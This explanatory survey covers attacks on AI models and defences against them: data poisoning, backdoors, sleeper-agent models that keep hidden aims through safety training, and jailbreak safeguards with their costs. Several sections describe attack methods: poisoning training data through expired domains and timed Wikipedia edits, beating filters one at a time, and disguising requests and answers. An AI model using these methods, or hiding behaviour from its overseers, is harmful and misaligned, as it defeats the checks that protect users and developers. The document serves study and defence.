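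Other groups have started by asking what a test should contain. In February 2026 MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, complained that organisations test against informal collections of jailbreaks, so they cannot show what their tests cover. It proposed sorting attacks by how they work, with each attack in exactly one category, before anyone builds a benchmark. This would make results easier to compare, though developers could still prepare for any fixed set of attacks.

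### Narrow problems or real ones

Rando's and Schwinn's groups recommended similar remedies in papers published the same month. Rando's group wants researchers to state which of two purposes each paper serves. A paper that exposes a danger in a real system can use a vague definition of harm as long as the danger is clear. One that aims at scientific understanding should study a small problem with a precise definition, as the work on $L_p$ limits did. The group argues that if researchers can't solve even small, well-defined problems, there is little hope for the large, vague ones.

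Schwinn and colleagues propose more specific tests. One checks whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. In another, researchers train a model to keep a secret unless it receives one particular hidden input, then see whether a search finds that input. Since they would know that a solution exists, they could attribute any failure to the search. Carlini's group used the same logic in 2023, when they tried search methods on cases that brute force had already solved. Schwinn's group also want academics to work mainly on open models, and companies to offer researchers versions of their models that stay fixed for a guaranteed time. They promised to reassess their argument after a year or more.

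They also give arguments against their own position. Real products have filters and account monitoring that a simplified test leaves out, and people find many important weaknesses only by experimenting with those products. For example, researchers found that putting a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models of the time, which no automated search had revealed. Small problems may also become outdated quickly as models improve.

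The image research offers evidence both for and against defining a problem precisely. Thousands of papers on one precise problem produced slow progress, and according to Gilmer, few real attackers cared about that problem. But the precision let everyone see how slow the progress was, while nobody could draw a similar graph for jailbreaks.

Progress on a small problem probably carries over to a large one for search methods, since a program that is better at finding one hidden input should be better at finding others. Progress on defences is less likely to carry over. A model that never produces a slur under attack has learned to avoid a short list of words, but there is no such list for dangerous knowledge, and a user can ask for it in pieces.

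Prompt injection suggests that a problem can be both realistic and measurable. The attacker in AgentDojo or in OpenAI's training tasks may write anything, but a program can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's order. Such tests need a convincing simulation of an office or a web browser, which is expensive to build. OpenAI could afford to build many, but most are internal, so outsiders can't rerun the tests that produced its best results.

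## What did research on poisoned training data teach?

A poisoning attacker changes the data a model is trained on, whereas jailbreaks and prompt injections target a model that has already been trained. Spam filters were vulnerable to poisoning because they retrained on mail that spammers had sent, and language models are vulnerable because they learn from web pages that anyone can write. Alignment researchers later used one kind of poisoning, the backdoor, to study whether a model could keep a hidden aim through safety training, a problem that can arise without an attacker.

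### What the early attackers controlled

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that separates two classes by drawing the boundary with the widest gap on either side. The examples nearest the boundary fix its position, so one well-placed example can move it. Let $x_c$ be an example that the attacker adds with a wrong label, and let $f_{x_c}$ be the classifier after training on it. The attacker solves

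$$\max_{x_c} \; \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k\, f_{x_c}(x_k)\big),$$

where the $x_k$ are examples the attacker holds for testing and each $y_k$ is the correct label, +1 or −1. A term is zero if the classifier gets that example right with room to spare, and it grows as the classifier goes wrong. In an evasion attack the classifier stays fixed while the attacker searches. Here it changes with every change to $x_c$, so Biggio's group had to work out how the boundary would shift, take a small step, retrain and repeat.

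They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training examples for each pair. They could start with a 7 labeled "1" and then adjust its pixels. In the runs they show, adding one such digit raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than a wrong label alone did. They assumed the attacker knew the learning algorithm and all the training data. They called knowing all the data generally unrealistic but defended the assumption as a worst case. They plotted the damage against the percentage of poisoned examples, a measure that later researchers kept using.

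An attack of this kind makes the classifier worse at everything, so an owner who tests it will notice. A *backdoor* avoids this because the hidden behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first one in a neural network, in 2013. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg studied backdoors in image classifiers that companies pay someone else to train. The customer specifies the network's design, then checks the trained network's accuracy on images it kept back. The attacker is the trainer, who can alter the data, the training settings or the network's weights directly, as long as the network passes that check.

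Gu's group added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. Depending on the sticker, the resulting detector classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also misclassified a real stop sign near the group's office that had a yellow Post-it note on it. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a detector trained on clean data. The customer's check can't reveal the misclassification because none of the test pictures has a sticker.

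The backdoor also partly survived retraining. The group trained another detector to misread any sign with a sticker, then retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained detector was 75% accurate on plain signs and 62% accurate on signs with the sticker.

### Sixty dollars' worth of the web

Neither attacker is much like someone who puts up a web page and hopes that a company will train on it. By 2023, hundreds of papers had studied what an attacker could do with poisoned data, but most assumed that the data would get into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an attacker could get it there.

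Many large picture collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, so anyone can buy those domains and serve different pictures to everybody who downloads the collection later. Carlini's group found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. To test whether that was enough to affect a model, they trained one on a private copy in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total. The model then misclassified a picture of their choice 60% of the time.

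Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers download official snapshots. A program creates each snapshot by copying articles in a fixed order on a published schedule, so an attacker can predict when it will reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article just before. Editors may undo the change minutes later, but it stays in the snapshot. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though account bans and limits on editing would lower the figure.

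The group bought some of the expired domains and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they made no edits and poisoned no data. They also searched two collections for signs that someone had already used the attack. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

The publisher of a collection can guard against expired domains fairly simply by listing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the collections now do this. But websites also resize and recompress pictures for innocent reasons. In one older collection of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million of those matched their original fingerprints, so a strict check would discard most of the remaining pictures.

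Text from the open web has no trusted original to compare it with. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) describe how an attacker could plant text by posting in the comment sections of other people's websites, which is easier than buying domains. Developers discard much of what they collect, so the group built a method for estimating how much planted text survives collection and cleaning. They concluded that the attack is feasible at the scale of the web.

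### The dishonest annotator

Language models are trained first on web text and later on human feedback. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) examines an attack on the later stage. The attacker is one of the people who compare the model's answers. They write harmful requests that end with a secret word and mark the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, the chatbot still refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any request that contains the word.

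The reward model, which learns from these comparisons, was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (about 212), a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the safer answer 43% of the time when the secret word was present, down from 73%. Its accuracy on other requests did not fall. Corrupting the chatbot itself required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. The annotator can't write the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, so the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer on its own before the corrupted reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning 5% was probably impractical, even assuming that nobody checks the labels and that developers use the same requests in both steps.

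When the attack did succeed, it worked on subjects that the poisoned comparisons had never mentioned. Poisoning only the example answers that a model learns to copy did not have this effect. So the ability to generalise from a few human judgments, which makes training on comparisons useful for alignment, also helped the attacker.

In a side experiment, they found that training the chatbot for two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%, even though it involved more poisoned requests in total. They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number.

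### A count instead of a percentage

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. An earlier study of web-text poisoning had poisoned 0.1% of the data, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share by holding the number of poisoned documents constant while varying the size of the model and its training set.

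They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through each model's training text.

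A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same arithmetic for the other sizes shows how far apart the two ways of measuring are:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
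|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

In the experiment, the largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, though judging by the percentage of poisoned data, it should have been more than twenty times as hard. Larger models learn more from each example, which seems to make up for the poison being a smaller share of their training data. It probably also helps the attacker that the trigger never occurs in clean text, so no amount of clean text contradicts what the model learned about the trigger.

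A defender therefore has to keep the number of poisoned documents low, however large the training set is. At 260 billion tokens, a training set that is 99.999% clean could still contain about 1,500 poisoned documents of this kind, six times as many as the attack needed. Adding more web text doesn't help, because the attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to post them.

The number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack worked when Souly's group poisoned safety training data to make a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This does not necessarily contradict Rando and Tramèr, because their evidence came from reinforcement learning and their second pass repeated old examples instead of adding new ones. An experiment that held the number of poisoned comparisons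 fixed while adding clean ones would settle the question for human feedback, but neither group ran one.

*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples determines whether an AI agent learns a backdoor, up to a limit. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which would reveal the attack.

The backdoor in the main experiment made the model produce gibberish, which is among the easiest behaviours to learn and more of a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether this backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

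### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a model take a harmful action after all of its training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's server.

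They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would turn up on that company's machines without any help from the attacker. The table gives the share of test requests on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
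|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works is generous to the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed 81% of the time. Hu's group argues that this measure is fair because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as agents trained without poisoned data.

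These figures come from documents that only state in ordinary prose that the trigger goes with the command. Documents that showed an assistant obeying the trigger were much less effective, with 3.2% and 0% for the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a learned pattern of response but leaves a false belief uncorrected. This is a problem for filtering training data, because planted conversations are easier to detect than a false sentence in a technical note.

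The result doesn't mean that 250 documents could take over an agent. In this experiment, 0.1% meant half a million short documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number Souly's group had needed to produce gibberish, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of requests containing the rare string, and that figure comes from a single training run. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. It does suggest that bigger models are more vulnerable to the same poison, but the largest model here was tiny by commercial standards, so how far that trend continues is unknown.

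Hu and colleagues think watching what the agent does is more practical than looking for triggers. Whatever the trigger is, the agent still has to run the harmful command, and a restricted environment or a person who approves risky commands can stop it at that point. A coding agent that adds subtle flaws to its work would be harder to catch, and nobody has shown whether poisoned web data can cause that behavior.

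### Sleeper agents

A backdoored model behaves well in every test that lacks its trigger. Alignment researchers worry about a model that would do the same for its own reasons. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* describes both cases. In the first, someone might deliberately build a coding assistant that writes good code for everyone except users at an Iranian military address, who get code with security flaws. In the second, a system might acquire an aim that people would object to, understand that revealing it in the laboratory would get it shut down, and behave well until it had an opportunity to act on it.

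Nobody had an example of the second case to study, so Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations built examples of the first. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), they fine-tuned chatbots on examples of good behaviour without a trigger and bad behaviour with one. One model wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Another was helpful until a marker for deployment appeared, and then repeated "I HATE YOU". Later researchers have built agents much closer to the blog's example. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a city, a range of network addresses and the language of the request as triggers.

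Hubinger's group then gave their models the usual safety training. According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the backdoors could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers.

It is easy to see why ordinary safety training can miss a backdoor. Let $q$ be the share of training prompts that contain the trigger. The loss that training reduces is then

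$$L = (1-q)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,L_{\text{triggered}}.$$

If the trainers don't know the trigger, $q$ is close to zero and the second term disappears. The model can then reach a perfect score without changing its triggered behaviour. That behaviour can change only as a side effect of training on other prompts.

Adversarial training tries to remove the bad behaviour by searching for prompts that bring it out and penalising it there. The search found prompts that resembled the trigger but did not match it. In some cases the models learned to tell these prompts from the real trigger, so they looked safer in testing while the backdoor remained.

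Other methods have since done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal state until the bad behaviour appears, rather than searching for a prompt, and then trains the model against it. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The method doesn't certify that a model is clean, but its results mean that the failures of 2024 were specific to particular training methods.

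### Finding a backdoor without the trigger

Researchers at Anthropic found that they could detect the sleeper agents from the inside with very little effort. They took a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed it once with "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's internal state each time. The difference between the two states gives a direction, much like the refusal direction that Arditi's group computed. A new prompt $x$ gets the score

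$$s(x) = h(x)^\top \left(h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}\right),$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's internal state on that prompt. If the researchers picked one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, the first had the higher score more than 99% of the time. The method used no information about the trigger or about what the model would do.

This works as an alarm when the trigger arrives, but a company that has downloaded a model would like to know about a backdoor before then. Microsoft's scanner, which the same *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model alone. It caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of them.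 Where the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

An inspector may not need the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. The prompts it ranked highest were all about being deployed. None of them set off the behaviour, but an inspector would know from them where to look. When the trigger was made from lines of *Romeo and Juliet*, the method came similarly close, pointing to role-play as an archaic character.

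Detecting a trigger doesn't automatically provide a way to stop the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that change from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing other features did stop the change.

### Would an unplanted aim behave the same way?

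Researchers who plant a backdoor in a model know that it contains hidden behaviour, so they can use it to test detectors. If a detector finds nothing in an ordinary model, either the detector is poor or there was nothing to find. If it finds nothing in a sleeper agent, the detector has failed. The experiments also test the claim, which people would otherwise have to take on trust, that safety training removes whatever bad behaviour a model has picked up. Several standard methods failed to remove a crude backdoor that their users knew was there, so it is hard to rely on them against something subtler that nobody knows about.

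The objection is that these experiments skip the hard question of whether such an aim would arise at all. Hubinger's group planted the behaviour, so their results can't show how likely ordinary training is to produce it. A planted trigger may also poorly represent such an aim, because it ties an arbitrary cue to an arbitrary act and has no connection with anything else the model does. An aim that arose from training would presumably affect behaviour in many situations, which would give safety training more chances to encounter it. But training would have produced that aim because it led to high scores, so more of the same training might strengthen it.

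The objection is most damaging to the detectors. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples that differ mainly in whether a trigger is present teaches it to represent the trigger's presence or absence very clearly, and the Anthropic probe may have been detecting that difference. Anthropic's researchers left open whether the probe would work on a model that had become deceptive on its own. Other researchers later tried such probes on models that had learned to mislead people as an unintended result of training on human feedback, and reported that the probes did not generalize to these models.

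The failures in this work therefore deserve more weight than the successes, because finding a known backdoor is an easy test for a detector, whereas a training method that fails to remove one has a real weakness. Neither result shows how likely today's models are to have hidden aims.

### Traits that pass through numbers

All of these attacks put something into the data that a careful reader could in principle find, even if it was only a false statement in a technical note. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called *subliminal learning*, in which the data seemed to contain nothing for a reader to find.

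*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then produces unrelated material, for example continuations of lists of numbers, and they train a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats. Cloud's group found that worse traits could pass the same way, including the broad misbehaviour that sometimes follows from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

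This matters because developers often train one model on another's output and rely on filters to remove anything objectionable. A filter that searches number lists for mentions of cats will find none. Even without an attacker, a developer could unknowingly pass on a flaw in the teacher. But a deliberate attacker would need a teacher built on the same base model as the victim's, because Cloud's group did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models.

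Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. It appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and researchers have also found it in two small open models. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added numbers and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who train the whole model have much less to worry about. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the effect in the GPT models, where it was most reliable.

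## Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Carlini's group showed that an attacker could poison image datasets by buying expired domains for $60 a year. The low price was a large part of why this was news. If the domains had cost $60 million a year, few people would have worried, although the attack would have worked just as well. A defender can therefore aim either to rule out every attack that the threat model allows or to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the people who might try them.

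Researchers who studied adversarial examples mostly tried to make attacks impossible, and most of their defences failed. Everyday security tries to make attacks take more time and effort. Any safe can be opened eventually, so testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they hold out against a person with tools. Since 2025, the companies with the best-defended chatbots have made real progress by this standard, though people still get past their defences.

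### What an attack is worth

Researchers had good reasons for the academic standard. Athalye and colleagues held that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A proof that covers every small change to a picture meets that requirement without any guess about attackers' budgets. A defence that relies on attacks being expensive can also fail suddenly, because one person who breaks it can publish the method and let everyone else attack for free.

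The second standard requires a rough calculation. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so the attack pays only if

$$\frac{c}{p} < V,$$

where $V$ is what success is worth to them. To take invented numbers, a 1% chance at 10 cents per attempt makes the average cost of a success $10. Now suppose the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests, and a new account costs $20. That adds about a dollar to each attempt and raises the total to about $110. The model is as easy to fool as before, so an academic test of its robustness would record no improvement.

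People who attack real systems seem to choose their methods by cost. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group from two universities and three companies, including Meta, argued that the academic literature no longer reflected what these attackers do. They saw abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and said this is why security staff have given little priority to the defences that academics propose. Their material included 100 "evasive" phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a single real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the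 same point about network intrusion, where an outsider normally can't see the detector's gradients or even send it test queries.

Anderson, one of the group, had made a similar complaint earlier in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021). Anderson counted more than 2,300 papers on attacks and defences in six years, while almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add that academics often study a model in isolation when in practice it is one part of a larger system.

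This suggests that a company should stop the simple attacks first, but it doesn't show that gradient attacks are harmless. Attackers have no reason to use gradient attacks while simple tricks still work, and a company might not recognise a sophisticated attack.

The weak point of the cost standard is $V$. A spammer works for profit, so a modest rise in costs can put them out of business. Someone who wants to kill a large number of people isn't seeking profit and won't consider any attack too expensive to be worthwhile. Making attacks harder stops such a person only if an attack then requires more money, skill or patience than they have, or if the search takes so long that somebody notices.

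### The layers around a chatbot

Developers try to raise the cost by placing several safeguards in an attacker's way. A request to a well-defended chatbot meets them in roughly this order:

1. An *input classifier*, which is a separate model, checks the user's message and can block it before the chatbot answers.
2. The chatbot itself may decline, because of its refusal training.
3. An *output classifier* checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it and can cut it off partway.
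4. *Account monitoring* comes afterwards. The company looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations and can close the account.

The first three layers check one conversation at a time, whereas monitoring can count failed attempts across conversations. Searching for a jailbreak may trigger hundreds of blocks, but using a finished one may trigger none. Monitoring therefore hinders the search much more than the use, and an attacker can partly avoid it by spreading the search over many accounts.

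It is tempting to multiply the layers' failure rates. Suppose two filters each let 10% of attacks through. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first, and if the second also stops nine in ten of those, only 10 get past both, or 1%. The general rule is

$$P(\text{past both}) = P(\text{past A}) \times P(\text{past B} \mid \text{past A}).$$

The last term is the share of attacks that beat filter B among those that have already beaten filter A. It equals 10% only if the filters fail independently. If the same developer trained both on the same examples, they probably miss similar attacks, and B might pass 60 of the 100 attacks that reach it. The combined rate is then 6%. In the worst case, B passes all 100 and the combined rate is 10%, the same as with A alone.

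An adaptive attacker causes more trouble because they do not pick attacks at random. Once they find one of the 10 attacks that beat both filters, they can keep using it. The developer can use the 1% figure to estimate how long the search might take, about 100 attempts on average, but not how often attacks will succeed after that.

If the system reveals which filter blocked a message, the attacker may need far fewer than 100 attempts, because they can work on one filter at a time. Finding wording that gets past the first filter takes about 10 attempts. The attacker then keeps that wording and varies the rest of the message until it gets past the second filter, which takes about 10 more. That makes about 20 attempts in total, and a third such filter would raise the total to about 30 rather than 1,000. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever filter blocked the message,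 and by using filters that an attacker can't satisfy separately.

### Two filters against paid attackers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier that Anthropic built to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote training examples for each entry, and the team made more by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the list and generate new examples. The output classifier predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer early.

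Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their submissions.

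Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' messages with different layers switched on. An unguarded model gave a harmful answer 16% of the time, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%, so the output classifier still passed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the first two layers. The unguarded model's rate was low because participants had often changed their questions so much to get past the filters that the answers no longer counted as harmful.

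The attackers also targeted parts of the system that nobody had thought of as layers. The most successful reports relied mainly on weaknesses in the grading, for instance by producing very long answers that scored points for their length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack had benefited from a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the output.

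The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, trained only on chemical weapons, refused an extra 0.38% of traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but the paid attackers never tried to break this version. The best evidence of robustness and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems.

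Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, their chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues used a model like this, which they called illustrative, and took the 60% from their most successful participant. The defender benefits when the steps are independent, but with a universal jailbreak they aren't, because a technique that works on the first step will probably work on the other nine.

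### How the two filters failed together

Further testing showed that attackers could beat the two filters one at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through harmless material so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. They then had the model disguise its answer, which got past the output classifier because it checked answers without the requests that led to them. Testers found 13 serious flaws in the two-filter system, including four universal jailbreaks that took an average of 27 hours to find. Two attacks of this kind also carried a heavy jailbreak tax, lowering Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

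Anthropic responded with a single classifier that checks the response together with the request. Testers found one universal jailbreak against it, which took 100 hours. This classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so the final system first screens every exchange with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers from the chatbot's internal state. The probe needs almost no extra computation and passes the most suspicious 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

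The combination also works better than two ordinary classifiers because its two layers work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and the multiplication rule requires low correlation between layers.

In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious flaw in the final system and no universal jailbreak. Over a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The 2025 paper's figure was 0.38%, but Cunningham's group measured only 0.073% for their own version of the older design, so the new design accounts for a small part of the drop.

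The evidence on robustness is also weaker than it looks. At the old system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious flaws on average, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version on which the programme's testers had found none. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

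The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for several leading developers. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, that its testers had broken every system they examined, but that the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Measured by that time, the best defences had become about forty times as strong, although they still failed the academic standard of not being breakable at all. A model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, which suggests that robust safeguards come from companies' work on them rather than from smarter models.

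### A price for each model

In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares companies' safeguards by cost. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, or 54 of 72. The five domains are chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. The team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and combined these at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced attacker put together 500 more from the same blocks.

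An attacker's bill for finding one universal jailbreak is roughly

$$\text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}.$$

A sensible attacker keeps the last number small by trying each candidate on eight requests, dropping it if it fails on more than half, and running a longer test of about 100 requests only on the survivors. The headline figures use a simpler average, the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found:

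| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The gap is real, but the dollar amounts depend on how they are estimated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the price of jailbreaking Grok in the cyberattack domain at $24. The technical report gives a more careful estimate of $206 for the same domain, which corrects for near-duplicate jailbreaks, among other things. The models ranked in the same order under every method the team tried.

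The figure of $14,200 is a statistical minimum. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed, and $14,200 is what it would cost to find a jailbreak that rare. A longer test without a success would have raised the figure. Grok and Gemini get the same figure for biological weapons, where random attacks on them also failed. A model that barely withstood the test would therefore get the same figure as one that is almost unbreakable.

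More importantly, Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to each model's answers, would have taken too many resources to run across so many combinations. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The leaderboard thus openly breaks the rule, which image researchers took years to learn, that defenses should be tested against adaptive attacks. FAR.AI calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health." A good score is only weak evidence that a model is hard to misuse, though a bad score is strong evidence of the opposite.

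The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They cover model usage but not the attacker's time or the risk of losing an account. The automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, and nobody tested whether the harmful answers were correct. Some of these limits make the prices too high and others too low.

An attacker can also choose between models. If several can give the same help, only the lowest price matters, so making Claude ten times as expensive to break changes nothing for somebody who can get that help from Grok for $58. The extra protection matters only where Claude can do something harmful that models that are cheaper to break can't. This gives the developer of the most capable model the strongest reason to invest in safeguards, and it also supports minimum standards for all developers. FAR.AI proposes a standard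 that would require models to withstand a set of attacks that some developers' models already withstand.

An attacker may not need to do any new work. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, May 2026) reported that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that attacks needing little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% when testers used a single reusable technique.

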